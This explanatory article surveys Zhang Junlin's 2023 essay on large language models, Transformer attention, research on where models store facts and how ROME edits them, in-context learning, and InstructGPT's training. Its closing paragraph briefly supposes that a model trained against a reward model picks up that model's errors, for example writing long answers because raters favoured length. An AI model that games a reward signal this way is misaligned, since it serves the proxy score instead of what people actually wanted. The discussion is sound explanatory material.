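# Zhang Junlin's 2023 essay "The Road to AGI: Technical Essentials of Large Language Models"

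## The essay, its readers in China, and the change in language research it described

"The Road to AGI: Technical Essentials of Large Language Models" (通向AGI之路：大型语言模型（LLM）技术精要) is a long Chinese essay by Zhang Junlin of the social media company Sina Weibo. Zhang published it early in 2023, soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It discusses how large language models work and where they lead. A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can, though definitions vary.

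Chinese readers had reason to want such an explanation. According to *ChatGPT 调研报告*, a Harbin Institute of Technology survey by Che, Yang and colleagues dated 6 March 2023, ChatGPT opened on 30 November 2022 and reached a million active users within five days and a hundred million within two months. By the time of the survey, Baidu and Alibaba were building rivals and Fudan University had produced one.

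The essay's page on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, could not be accessed, so this account relies on other sources, and its description of the essay's argument has not been checked against the text. No independent source describes the intended audience, but the phrase "technical essentials" in the title suggests readers who wanted to know how the models work and could follow some engineering.

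Little about the author is on record elsewhere. A Junlin Zhang with a Sina Weibo address is one of the three authors of *FiBiNet++* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2022), but only the matching name and employer identify this person as the essay's author. The paper is about estimating how likely a user is to click on an advertisement or a recommended item (click-through-rate prediction). *FiBiNet++* reduces an existing model to between a twelfth and a sixteenth of its size and is slightly more accurate on three public datasets. On one of these it has 0.81 million parameters, excluding the tables that encode its inputs. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion, roughly 200,000 times as many. This is applied work at some distance from large language models, but the three researchers were clearly following that field, because they took the idea for the compression from LoRA,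 a method for adapting language models efficiently.

No reliable count of the essay's readers or reposts is known, and no Chinese paper is confirmed to cite it. The Harbin survey does not include Zhang among its hundred references, but this means little because nearly all of them are academic papers. The essay's absence from *ChatGPT 等大模型的语言处理机制及其理论蕴涵* (2024), a plain-language account of how these models work by the linguist Yuan Yulin of the University of Macau, is slightly more informative because that article also cites WeChat posts and a piece on the video site AcFun. Yuan's companion article of the same month, *ChatGPT 语境下语言学的挑战和出路* (2024), does not cite the essay either. It could still have had many readers among engineers and students, who can read and share an essay without citing it.

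### Transformers, pre-training and fine-tuning

The essay, as described second-hand, divides the recent history of language research into two steps. First, BERT and GPT, both from 2018, replaced the systems that researchers had designed separately for each task. Then GPT-3 and ChatGPT moved the field towards one general model that people direct in ordinary language. All four models share the same basic architecture.

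A generative language model such as GPT assigns a probability to a stretch of text by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces in order, each one given everything before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁)

The pieces are called tokens and are often words or parts of words. Training adjusts the parameters so that real text gets as high a probability as possible. In Yuan's example, the model receives "I like my coffee with cream and" and has to predict "sugar". The text already contains the right answer, so nobody needs to label it, and the training material can therefore run to hundreds of billions of words. For each example, an algorithm works backwards through the network, estimates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and nudges it accordingly.

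The network is a Transformer, a design from 2017. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways have vectors near one another. Each layer first applies attention, which mixes information between positions, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. For attention, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. It takes the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, scales the result, and converts the scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one. Token i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ of the values.

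Yuan illustrates attention with the fragment "John wants his bank to cash the". The query for "his" is in effect a search for a noun describing a male person. The key for "John" matches it, so information about John passes into the vector for "his". This example is simplified, since real queries and keys are long lists of numbers that seldom translate so neatly into words. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which perform separate attention steps in parallel. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so it performs 9,216 attention operations to predict the next token.

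Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. It uses general text and is not aimed at any particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as a few thousand translated sentences for a translation system. Pre-training is expensive but has to happen only once, and the resulting model can be fine-tuned for many specific tasks.

### One task in three periods

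Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative feeling. Che and colleagues use the example sentence 我太喜欢ChatGPT了 ("I like ChatGPT so much"), which works for all three periods.

Before 2018, a team might build a chain of programs for sentiment analysis. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so a segmenter first had to identify the two characters 喜欢 as one word, "like". A tagger marked the word as a verb. A parser worked out the grammatical structure, including who likes what and whether a "not" reverses the meaning. Finally, a classifier trained on hand-labelled sentences judged the sentiment. Segmentation, tagging and parsing were intermediate tasks. Users of a sentiment system didn't need a parse tree, but parsing mistakes could make the answer wrong, so whole research communities worked on parsing as a problem in its own right.

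BERT replaces this chain with a single model. The team takes the pre-trained model, adds a small output layer with two possible answers, and fine-tunes the whole model on labelled sentences. The model learns what it needs to know about word boundaries and negation during either pre-training or fine-tuning. The team still needs labelled data, though, and the resulting model only classifies sentiment. For translation, the team has to start again from the pre-trained version.

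GPT-3, in 2020, removed the second training stage as well. Che and colleagues give the model the sentence followed by "the sentiment of this sentence is" and a blank, and it fills in 褒义, "positive". Including one or a few worked examples in the prompt improves the result. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. ChatGPT is more convenient still, because the user can simply ask for the sentiment and then ask for a translation in the next message, without separate software for each task.

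### How well the two steps fit

The boldest claim in this history is that the intermediate tasks now matter less. The Harbin group came to the same view, writing that large models already contain the information that segmentation, tagging and parsing supply, so these tasks no longer need research of their own.

There is decent evidence for it. Yuan tested ChatGPT on sentences where it takes both grammar and common sense to tell who a pronoun refers to. In the first, Chen Liang sits behind Deng Zhong and cannot see the blackboard because he is too tall. Asked who is too tall, ChatGPT answered Deng Zhong, and it switched to Chen Liang when Yuan changed "tall" to "short". Yuan then changed the sentence so that Chen Liang *can* see the board, which reverses the correct answers, and ChatGPT got both right again. Four related sentences are a small sample, but a system matching surface patterns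 would have had trouble getting all four right, and nobody had given ChatGPT a rule for pronouns.

Yuan also describes a study by Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, of how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to three groups of attention heads. Two heads detect that "John" occurs twice, four suppress the repeated name, and three copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Together, these heads do part of what a parser would do, although GPT-2 was trained only to predict text.

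The Harbin survey's own tests fit less well with its conclusion. The group asked three chatbots to segment a tongue-twister about poisoning a poisonous snake, in which the character 毒 means both "poison" and "to poison". None of them segmented it correctly, and ChatGPT twice combined the noun and the verb into a single non-existent word. One trick sentence is too small a test to serve as a benchmark, and a model can get the meaning of a text without being able to mark its word boundaries on request. But segmentation was still a problem in March 2023 for anyone who wanted the segmentation itself, such as a lexicographer. Parsing was no longer a necessary step toward other tasks, but this did not mean it had been solved.

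The two-step scheme also starts late. Che and colleagues count five stages: small-scale expert knowledge from 1950, shallow machine learning from 1990, deep learning from 2010, pre-trained language models from 2018, and ChatGPT from 2023. Much of the change that seems due to BERT was already under way in the deep-learning years. Google's word2vec, which learned 300-number word vectors from millions of news articles, dates from 2013. Statistical methods had also begun to displace linguistics before pre-training completed the process. Yuan (2024) writes that ChatGPT and similar models have almost bypassed mainstream linguistic theory, but adds that "computational linguistics without linguistics" was already a sore point among linguists more than ten years earlier.

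Grouping BERT and GPT in one step also obscures a difference in their design. BERT uses the encoder half of the original Transformer, which processes a whole sentence at once. That suits classification, and in 2018 BERT drew more attention while GPT went largely unnoticed. GPT uses the decoder, which works from left to right and can therefore generate text. The Harbin group thought that reading in only one direction gives a weaker understanding of the user's input. They also saw two advantages over designs that combine both halves, which were that the decoder learns from all of the data in a batch instead of half, and that it fits twice as many layers into the same memory. The difference matters a good deal for the second step, because only the GPT line led to a model that people could talk to.

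The scheme is least detailed on the period between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Che and colleagues note that close evaluation had found GPT-3 brittle and poor at reasoning, and that opinion changed only with ChatGPT. In between, OpenAI trained one line of models on program code and another on written instructions, then merged them. It also added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2023), in *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向*, a review from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, name three key techniques behind ChatGPT: pre-trained models, in-context learning and human feedback. Their list probably explains better than the scheme why ChatGPT felt so different from GPT-3, because it separates being able to do a task from doing it the way a user wants.

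Other Chinese researchers emphasize scale. The first GPT had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 has 175 billion, with the basic design largely unchanged. *大型语言模型*, a Fudan University survey by Shu, Li and colleagues, starts from the observation that prediction error falls predictably as parameters and data increase. Yuan (2023) draws a similar lesson for linguistics in *人工智能大飞跃背景下的语言学理论思考*, arguing that large models, large data and computing power together can capture the statistical regularities of language. On this view, the two steps are part of one continuous increase in scale, and the changes in how people used the models followed from their size.

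Cost still stood in the way of a complete move to one general model in early 2023, although ChatGPT could already do some things its builders had not prepared it for. More than 96 per cent of the instructions used to train its immediate predecessor were in English, and Serbian was not among the twenty other languages, yet the Harbin group got correct translations when they tried Serbian on ChatGPT. Serbian may well have been in the pre-training text, so the model was extending its ability to follow instructions to Serbian more than learning the language. Che and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 once would take a single graphics processor 355 years and cost 4.6 million dollars at the cheapest cloud rates. They thought a small fine-tuned model might still be better value for tagging words in a text, or for answering questions about a passage that contains the answer, if enough labelled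 data existed. The same reasoning could well apply to high-volume sentiment classification.

The Harbin survey forecasts that the fifth of its stages, ChatGPT's, might last two or three years and end around 2025, because each earlier stage had lasted about half as long as the one before (forty years, twenty, about ten, five). The survey calls this a bold guess, and the pattern is inexact, since the survey's own dates give deep learning seven years, not ten. People still direct pre-trained language models in ordinary language in late 2026, so the fifth stage has lasted longer than forecast.

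The Harbin group's other account has aged better. It describes changes in how knowledge is stored and retrieved, rather than changes in research methods. Databases store knowledge precisely, but users have to learn a query language. The web stores it less precisely, and search engines retrieve it by keyword. A large language model stores it in its parameters, and anyone can retrieve it by asking, but the group's table lists its precision as "low".

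## Whether a model's knowledge is stored in its feed-forward layers

The Harbin group wrote that a language model stores its knowledge in its parameters, but this doesn't settle which ones. A prominent answer in early 2023 was the feed-forward layers. On this view, each layer is a memory made up of key-value pairs. The key detects a kind of text, and the value pushes the prediction towards certain words. The answer matters in practice because, if a few identifiable parameters hold the fact that Beijing is China's capital, an engineer could change that fact in the model without retraining it.

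### Keys, values and GPT-3's parameter count

Leaving out minor terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FFN(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the vector at one token position, each row of the matrix K is a key, and each row of V is the matching value. The layer takes the dot product of x with every key to get one score per key. In its simplest form, the function f sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer then multiplies each value by its score, sums the results, and adds the total to x.

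Suppose a model has read "The capital of China is", and attention has combined information about China and about capitals at the last position. One key might match this combination with a score of 3 and have a value that favours "Beijing". Another might match any text ending in "is" with a score of 0.5 and have a value that favours "a" and "the". If every other key scores zero or less, the output is 3 times the first value plus 0.5 times the second, so it favours "Beijing" most.

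Attention also has keys and values, but it computes them anew from each text. A feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed after training, so these layers are a natural place to look for facts that the prompt doesn't contain. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the Transformer's inventors mentioned this idea in 2017, the year they introduced the architecture.

The feed-forward layers certainly have room for a lot of facts. GPT-3 has 96 of them, each with 49,152 key-value pairs, which makes about 4.7 million pairs in total. Each key and each value is a vector of 12,288 numbers, so K and V have 12,288 × 49,152 ≈ 604 million parameters each, or 1.21 billion together per layer. Over 96 layers this makes about 116 billion, roughly two thirds of the model's 175 billion. Attention accounts for nearly all the rest, with four 12,288 × 12,288 matrices per layer, or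 58 billion parameters in total.

### What the keys respond to

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined what the pairs contain in a 16-layer Transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten keys per layer, or 160 of the model's 65,536. For each key, they found the 25 passages in the training text that gave it the highest scores, and graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly detected wording, while keys in layers 10 to 16 more often detected topics.

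The evidence about values is weaker. The team converted each value into a ranking of words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the passage best matching the value's key. In the first ten layers this almost never happened, and in the layers above, the rate rose to 3.5%. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most values still failed the test. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value in it. So if this model predicts "Beijing", it probably does so by adding up hundreds of small contributions, and the two-key example is the exception. The experiment covered patterns in text generally and did not test facts specifically.

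### Knowledge neurons and causal tracing

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did test facts, using BERT and fill-in-the-blank sentences. A neuron here is one key with its value, and its activation is the key's score. To measure how much neuron i contributes to the right answer, they raised its activation from zero to its normal level wᵢ in small steps and added up the effect on the answer's probability P:

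Attr(wᵢ) = wᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αwᵢ)/∂wᵢ dα

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" identified about four neurons per fact, out of the 36,864 in BERT's feed-forward layers, by keeping those that contributed strongly to the right answer across many phrasings of the fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two of different kinds shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence that called Dublin the capital and weakly to one that called it an iconic destination.

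These neurons clearly influence the answer, but a fall of 29% leaves most of its probability intact. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and adding the new one's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used a method they called causal tracing. For the Beijing example it needs three runs:

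1. The model reads "The capital of China is" normally, and the researchers record its internal states.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "China", so that "Beijing" becomes less likely.
3. They keep the noise but restore one internal state to its recorded value, and measure how much of the probability of "Beijing" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At this position, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about China as the model processes the word "China", and that attention later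 copies the relevant fact to the position where the model answers.

They tested this by writing new facts into one such layer, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value v when multiplied by a key k. The key is now the whole pattern of activations across the layer, where Geva and colleagues had treated each neuron as a separate memory. To make Nanjing the capital, ROME first averages the patterns that "China" produces after various random openings, which gives k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Nanjing" while changing its general description of China as little as possible. Finally it replaces W with

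Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which activation patterns are common, and the formula uses it to disturb the layer's other memories as little as possible.

### Three ways to correct a fact

If China moved its capital to Nanjing, developers could update the training data and retrain the model. It would then be trained on many different sentences that reflect the new fact and its consequences. But the old fact appears in a great many documents, and a full training run is expensive, so this approach is impractical for correcting a single fact, though reasonable when developing the next version of a model.

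Fine-tuning on the new fact takes much less compute, but gives little control over what else changes. Weight editing is meant to limit those unintended changes. Meng and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. They counted a change as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, both for the original sentence and for rephrasings. They also checked whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same. For example, an edit that moves Paris out of France should leave Marseille there.

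| Method | New answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME does much better than fine-tuning, but the comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage because it had to learn from one statement at a time. In practice, a developer could include other facts in the training to protect them. Meng and colleagues also presented ROME as a research tool that edits one fact at a time. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested editing methods with realistic question answering and found that they did far worse than earlier studies had reported, especially when many edits were made in sequence. It attributed the gap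 to unrealistic test conditions in the earlier work.

### Edits that do not reach implied facts

A model edited to name Nanjing as China's capital should also say that China's capital lies on the Yangtze and that Nanjing is the capital of the country where the Terracotta Army stands. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether edits have such consequences. It counts only successful edits and follow-up questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, ROME and two other methods averaged between 38% and 66%. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject, such as "the People's Republic of China", but they did much worse on questions that combined two facts.

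Telling the model to imagine that the new fact was true worked better, beating ROME by 29 points on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters without changing the weights. *MQuAKE* (2023) found a similar gap. Most editing methods made the model recall the new facts almost perfectly, but its accuracy on multi-step questions dropped sharply. Having the model write out the intermediate steps helped a lot.

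So the models could often draw the right conclusions once the new fact was in the text, but they had trouble using an edited fact in the middle of a computation without writing it out. ROME's design suggests one reason. Its edit responds to the pattern that the word "China" produces, and a question about the country of the Terracotta Army may never produce that pattern in the edited layer. Even when "China" does appear, "Nanjing" may emerge too late for the layers that recall facts about Nanjing. Both explanations are compatible with the original fact being stored in the feed-forward layers, but they make those layers look much less like a database, where one correction applies to every query.

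### Whether finding a fact helps to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, questioned whether locating a fact by causal tracing helps in editing it with ROME, as Meng and colleagues' work had suggested. For 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a given layer and how well ROME worked there. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%, so an engineer could edit layer 6 every time without tracing the fact first.

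ROME alone may be a weak test of whether tracing predicts editing success, because it succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation remained unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

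Hase and colleagues' explanation was that many layers can hold a given fact, and that an edit to one can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer *can* supply "Nanjing", but is little evidence of where "Beijing" came from. This removes one of Meng and colleagues' two arguments, the one based on editing. It does not affect the tracing results, which Hase and colleagues still considered informative about where the model carries a fact while it computes.

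Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, have since examined this more closely in two models with 8 billion parameters. In the Beijing example, their method passes the representation of "China" through only some of the layers. In the layers it skips, it substitutes what the model computes for another country, such as Japan. If the answer is still "Beijing", the model did not need the skipped layers. Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be retrieved through at least one different set of layers. The researchers suggest that an edit works when it changes a step that the computation needs, wherever the fact may be. Because their method skips whole layers, it can't separate the role of the feed-forward part from that of attention.

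### Whether the neurons hold knowledge

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the second made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't plural but tends to come before plural nouns. Changing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words occur together, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

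They found ROME's edits just as narrow. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and that Rome is the capital of Italy. After they edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

Meng and colleagues had already reported that each direction of a fact needs its own edit. Training text contains both "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "Canada's capital is Ottawa", so a model could well learn the two separately. In that case, the failed reversal shows that ROME changed one of several associations, and the others could still be in feed-forward layers. The grammar result is also to be expected from Geva and colleagues' work, in which keys responded to many kinds of patterns. Part of the dispute is therefore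 about what "knowledge" means. If knowing a fact includes being able to state it in reverse, Niu and colleagues have a strong case, because an edited model often can't.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) raises a more serious problem for knowledge neurons. It repeats Dai and colleagues' attribution method on 20 prompts in one layer of a different model, and finds largely the same neurons every time, whether the answer is Paris, Berlin or Jupiter. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper interprets this to mean that these neurons make common function words more likely, and that the facts come through attention. The sample is small, and the result conflicts with that of Dai and colleagues, who measured almost no overlap in BERT, so the two models may work differently. Even so, it shows that a high attribution score does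 not prove that a neuron stores a fact.

The evidence is better for single neurons that identify a *subject*. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for the neuron that responded most consistently to each of 200 well-known people and places. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. Reversing the sign of the Obama neuron's activation nearly wiped out the model's recall of facts about Obama and left facts about Trump almost untouched. The effect was similarly specific for 131 of the 200 subjects. The team then replaced names with a placeholder and activated the matching neuron. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron. The effects were weaker in the other six models they tested. A "China" neuron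 of this kind would give access to many facts about China, not only that Beijing is its capital.

### What survives of the thesis

The broad claim that feed-forward layers play a large part in recalling facts has held up fairly well. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that removing feed-forward layers affects the prediction of factual words more than removing attention does. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.78 on the paper's measure of recall, restoring attention in the first layer recovered 0.24, and restoring both recovered 0.94. No individual feed-forward layer contributed more than about 0.03, so in this model too, no single layer could be identified as the one that contains Beijing.

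In some accounts, though, attention stores facts as well as moving them. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, still lists storage in feed-forward layers and storage in attention as rival hypotheses. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows mathematically that one can construct a network that recalls facts with attention alone, so either hypothesis is possible in principle. The formula for the feed-forward layer therefore can't settle where a trained model keeps its facts, and researchers have to measure this for each kind of model.

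Some engineers have built the memory that the thesis describes. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) replaces some feed-forward layers with tables of several million trainable keys and values. For each token, the layer mixes the values of only the few best-matching keys, whereas an ordinary feed-forward layer computes a score for every key. Engram, the module introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), uses short sequences of tokens to look up stored vectors directly, and the rest of the network weights the result according to context. Its developers, who have scaled it to a model with 27 billion parameters, argue that fixed knowledge, such as the name of a capital, should be looked up, and that running it through the same layers as reasoning wastes computation.

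## How prompts, instructions and written reasoning direct a model

Most people change a model's behavior by changing the text they give it rather than its weights. Suppose the text is this word problem: "A library has 5 shelves with 12 books each and lends out 17 books. How many are left?" A user can put a few other word problems and their answers before it, and the model continues the pattern with a number. The user can also add an instruction, such as "Solve this problem and give only the number". If the user asks for the working instead, the model writes 5 × 12 = 60 and 60 − 17 = 43 before it answers.

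None of these prompts changes a parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares in-context learning to long-term memory loss, because the model retains nothing from the examples once they are gone. A model that has only been pre-trained often handles instructions without examples badly. It has learned to continue text, and a plausible continuation of one word problem is another word problem. Developers correct this with further training, which does change the parameters. *A Survey of Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, also separates post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, from ways of using the finished model, which include examples and prompts.

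### Examples with wrong answers

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that language models perform almost as well when the examples in their prompts are given random answers. In sentiment classification, for instance, this means keeping the example sentences but labelling them "positive" or "negative" at random. Wrong answers should confuse a model that works out the task from its examples, but scores fell by at most 5 points in nearly every model, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The study tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, all classification or multiple choice, normally with 16 examples in each prompt.

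Other changes lowered scores more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model which answers are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the reply. These results offer little evidence about the library problem, which has no short list of possible answers.

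Even for classification, the averages hid large differences between datasets. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the test on 17 datasets in a slightly different set-up, and accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. On one hate-speech dataset, the model GPT-J scored up to 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability a model gives to the right label, which can drop a long way before the model's top choice changes. Giving the examples random labels almost always lowered this probability on tasks the model could already do, and the damage grew with the number of examples. They also asked models to tell which of two of the researchers had written a private message, a task that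 could not have been in any training text. Accuracy rose well above chance, so models can learn something new from a prompt.

How readily they do so depends on the model. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels, so that every positive example was labelled "negative". Measured against the true labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version never dropped clearly below chance, so instruction tuning had made it rely more on the ordinary meaning of the words.

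This pull from pre-training still appears in later work. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed many more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than a persona. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), models had to propose hypotheses that explained the examples, and even reversing the labels usually changed accuracy by less than 3%.

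Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the random-label result in models of up to 8 billion parameters and then gave all eight examples the same label. When every example said "cat", the models recognized descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. With nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", they put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu treats this as a failure, though a person shown eight such examples might also answer "foo". More tellingly, the middle layers of one model, Llama-3.2-1B, favoured "dog" over "cat" almost every time, but its upper layers then overrode them.

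### Whether a prompt works like training

Damai Dai, who also led the knowledge-neuron study, proposed that the examples in a prompt act as a temporary round of training. The argument of Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, starts from gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting parameters in training. After gradient descent on inputs xᵢ with error signals eᵢ, a simple linear layer computes

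(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Without softmax, the step that turns scores into weights that sum to one, attention to the examples in a prompt adds the term Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). A gradient descent update to a linear layer adds a sum of the same form to the layer's output, with error signals instead of values and training inputs instead of keys. Attending to examples therefore acts like a weight update that lasts as long as the prompt.

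To check this on real models, Dai and colleagues took two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and either gave them examples in the prompt or fine-tuned them on the same examples. On average, the prompted models got right more than 85% of the cases that fine-tuning had newly corrected. But on one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 92.7% with examples in the prompt and 73.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 70.5% with neither. With prompting, it got right 91.8% of the reviews that fine-tuning had newly corrected, but this is close to its accuracy on all the reviews, so it is weak evidence that prompting works like fine-tuning.

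Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raised a different objection. A prompted model's answers change when the examples are reordered, but gradient descent on the whole batch gives the same result in any order. Versions of gradient descent that depend on order were still much less sensitive to it than LLaMA-7B was. Fine-tuning also ranked the possible next words differently from prompting. Shen and colleagues called the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

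One form of it turned out to be exactly true. Let a be the attention output for a token without the examples, and a + δ the output with them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that removing the examples and adding

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to the first matrix W of the feed-forward layer leaves the result unchanged, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). This is a rank-one change, like a ROME edit. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the designs of Llama and Gemma, but the update is different for every token, so no single edit can stand in for the prompt.

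The result does not explain why trained models learn from examples. Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never carries out this update, and that one can write any series of added changes as gradient descent on some objective. The identity holds even for an untrained network with random weights, which learns nothing useful from examples. A trained model's ability to learn from them must therefore depend on what its weights acquired in training.

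Small models give some idea of how in-context learning might work. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer Transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which jump between ten states with fixed probabilities. When the training data came from only a few chains, the network learned to identify which chain had produced a sequence and used that chain's memorized probabilities. With many chains, it estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself. It did this with an induction head, an attention circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and the states that followed them.

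Something similar may explain why the label experiments disagree. A model can recognize sentiment classification as a familiar task, so the labels matter less, but it has to learn the style of two strangers' messages from the examples in the prompt. The idea that large language models handle the two tasks differently in this way is a guess. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how models condense the examples into a single internal vector, but adds that how such vectors form and work remains poorly understood.

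### Training a model to follow instructions

OpenAI's InstructGPT, which led to ChatGPT, was meant to make examples unnecessary for ordinary requests. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists its three components as supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning:

1. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-3 on these demonstrations.
2. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). A lead of 2 points corresponds to 88%.
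3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the version that came out of step 1.

A reward model trained on people's rankings of a limited set of answers can score any number of new ones. The language model trained on those scores also picks up the reward model's mistakes. If the raters tended to prefer long answers, the language model would learn to write long ones.

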